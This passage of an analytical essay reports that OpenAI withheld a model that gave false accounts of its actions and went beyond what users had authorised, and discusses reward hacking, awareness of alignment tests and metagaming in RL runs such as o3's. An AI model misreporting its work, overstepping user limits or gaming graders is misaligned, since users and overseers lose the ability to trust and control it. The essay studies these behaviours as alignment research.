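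Two months later, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October after running internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in these tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for either deception or staying within what users had authorised.

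Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also improved by giving up on tasks less often. The two changes may well have a common cause. A tendency to push through obstacles helps a model finish its work but also leads it to exceed the limits a user has set, so rewarding finished tasks would strengthen both behaviours unless the grader penalised overstepping. Without that penalty, the reward could not have distinguished a model that persisted within the limits from one that ignored them, although OpenAI's tests did detect the difference.

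A decision to release or withhold one model supplies at most one bit of selection on average, and what the developer does next may affect later models more than that decision does. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the new training problems resemble the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, passing those tests will be weaker evidence about its successors. The press accounts all rely on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting and give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the tests separate good motives from bad.

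### From observed rates to bits

Observation can show how often a motive, or at least the reasoning that goes with it, appears in real models, but it is harder to convert that rate into bits of selection. When the o3 run raised the share of samples showing awareness of alignment tests from 2% to 20.6%, the odds rose by a factor of about 13, or 3.7 bits. If training followed Bayes' rule, the rewards would have supplied 3.7 bits of discriminating information. But policy gradient can make an already more common behaviour still more common without any such information, and it can fail to use the information available from rewards when the model never tries the rewarded behaviour.

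A proper estimate of the bits requires the number of attempts in the run, the errors in its graders and how often the model exploited them. Developers publish little of this. METR's report covers the agents' motives but not where they came from, because it leaves out earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Even full access might not be enough. *Physics of RL* calls analysing existing runs "hopelessly difficult" because nobody can study each assumption separately in them.

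The small number of runs examined also limits this evidence. If a motive appears in the only run examined, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it arises in at least 5% of runs. Finding it in 20 out of 20 independent runs would raise that lower bound to 86%. Højmark and colleagues studied a single run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming has also increased in more recent runs at OpenAI, which makes a fluke unlikely, though those runs presumably share many methods.

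### Pretraining or reward

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that pretraining still substantially shapes how current models behave after RL. Part of their evidence is that there are hacks many models never discover. The low rate of successful hacking in the o3 run and the near absence of metagaming in everyday use also fit this view.

But pretraining can't explain what changed during the o3 run, because the early and late checkpoints had the same pretraining. Redwood's models likewise differ from the originals only in the RL that taught them to cheat. Safety training may reverse such changes for a time. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than its RL checkpoints. A reader in the discussion of that work quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as having seen reasoning about reward increase again when a safety-trained model received more capabilities training,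 though they had not looked into this in depth. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves expect the influence of pretraining to shrink as developers use more RL.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pretraining supplies the idea of a grader and most of a model's everyday habits, and RL can change how often the model acts on that idea. Released models are a poor sample for deciding between the two positions, because they have already passed their developers' tests. A survey of them will never include GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. If released models rarely chase reward in ordinary use, that may be partly because developers held back models that did.
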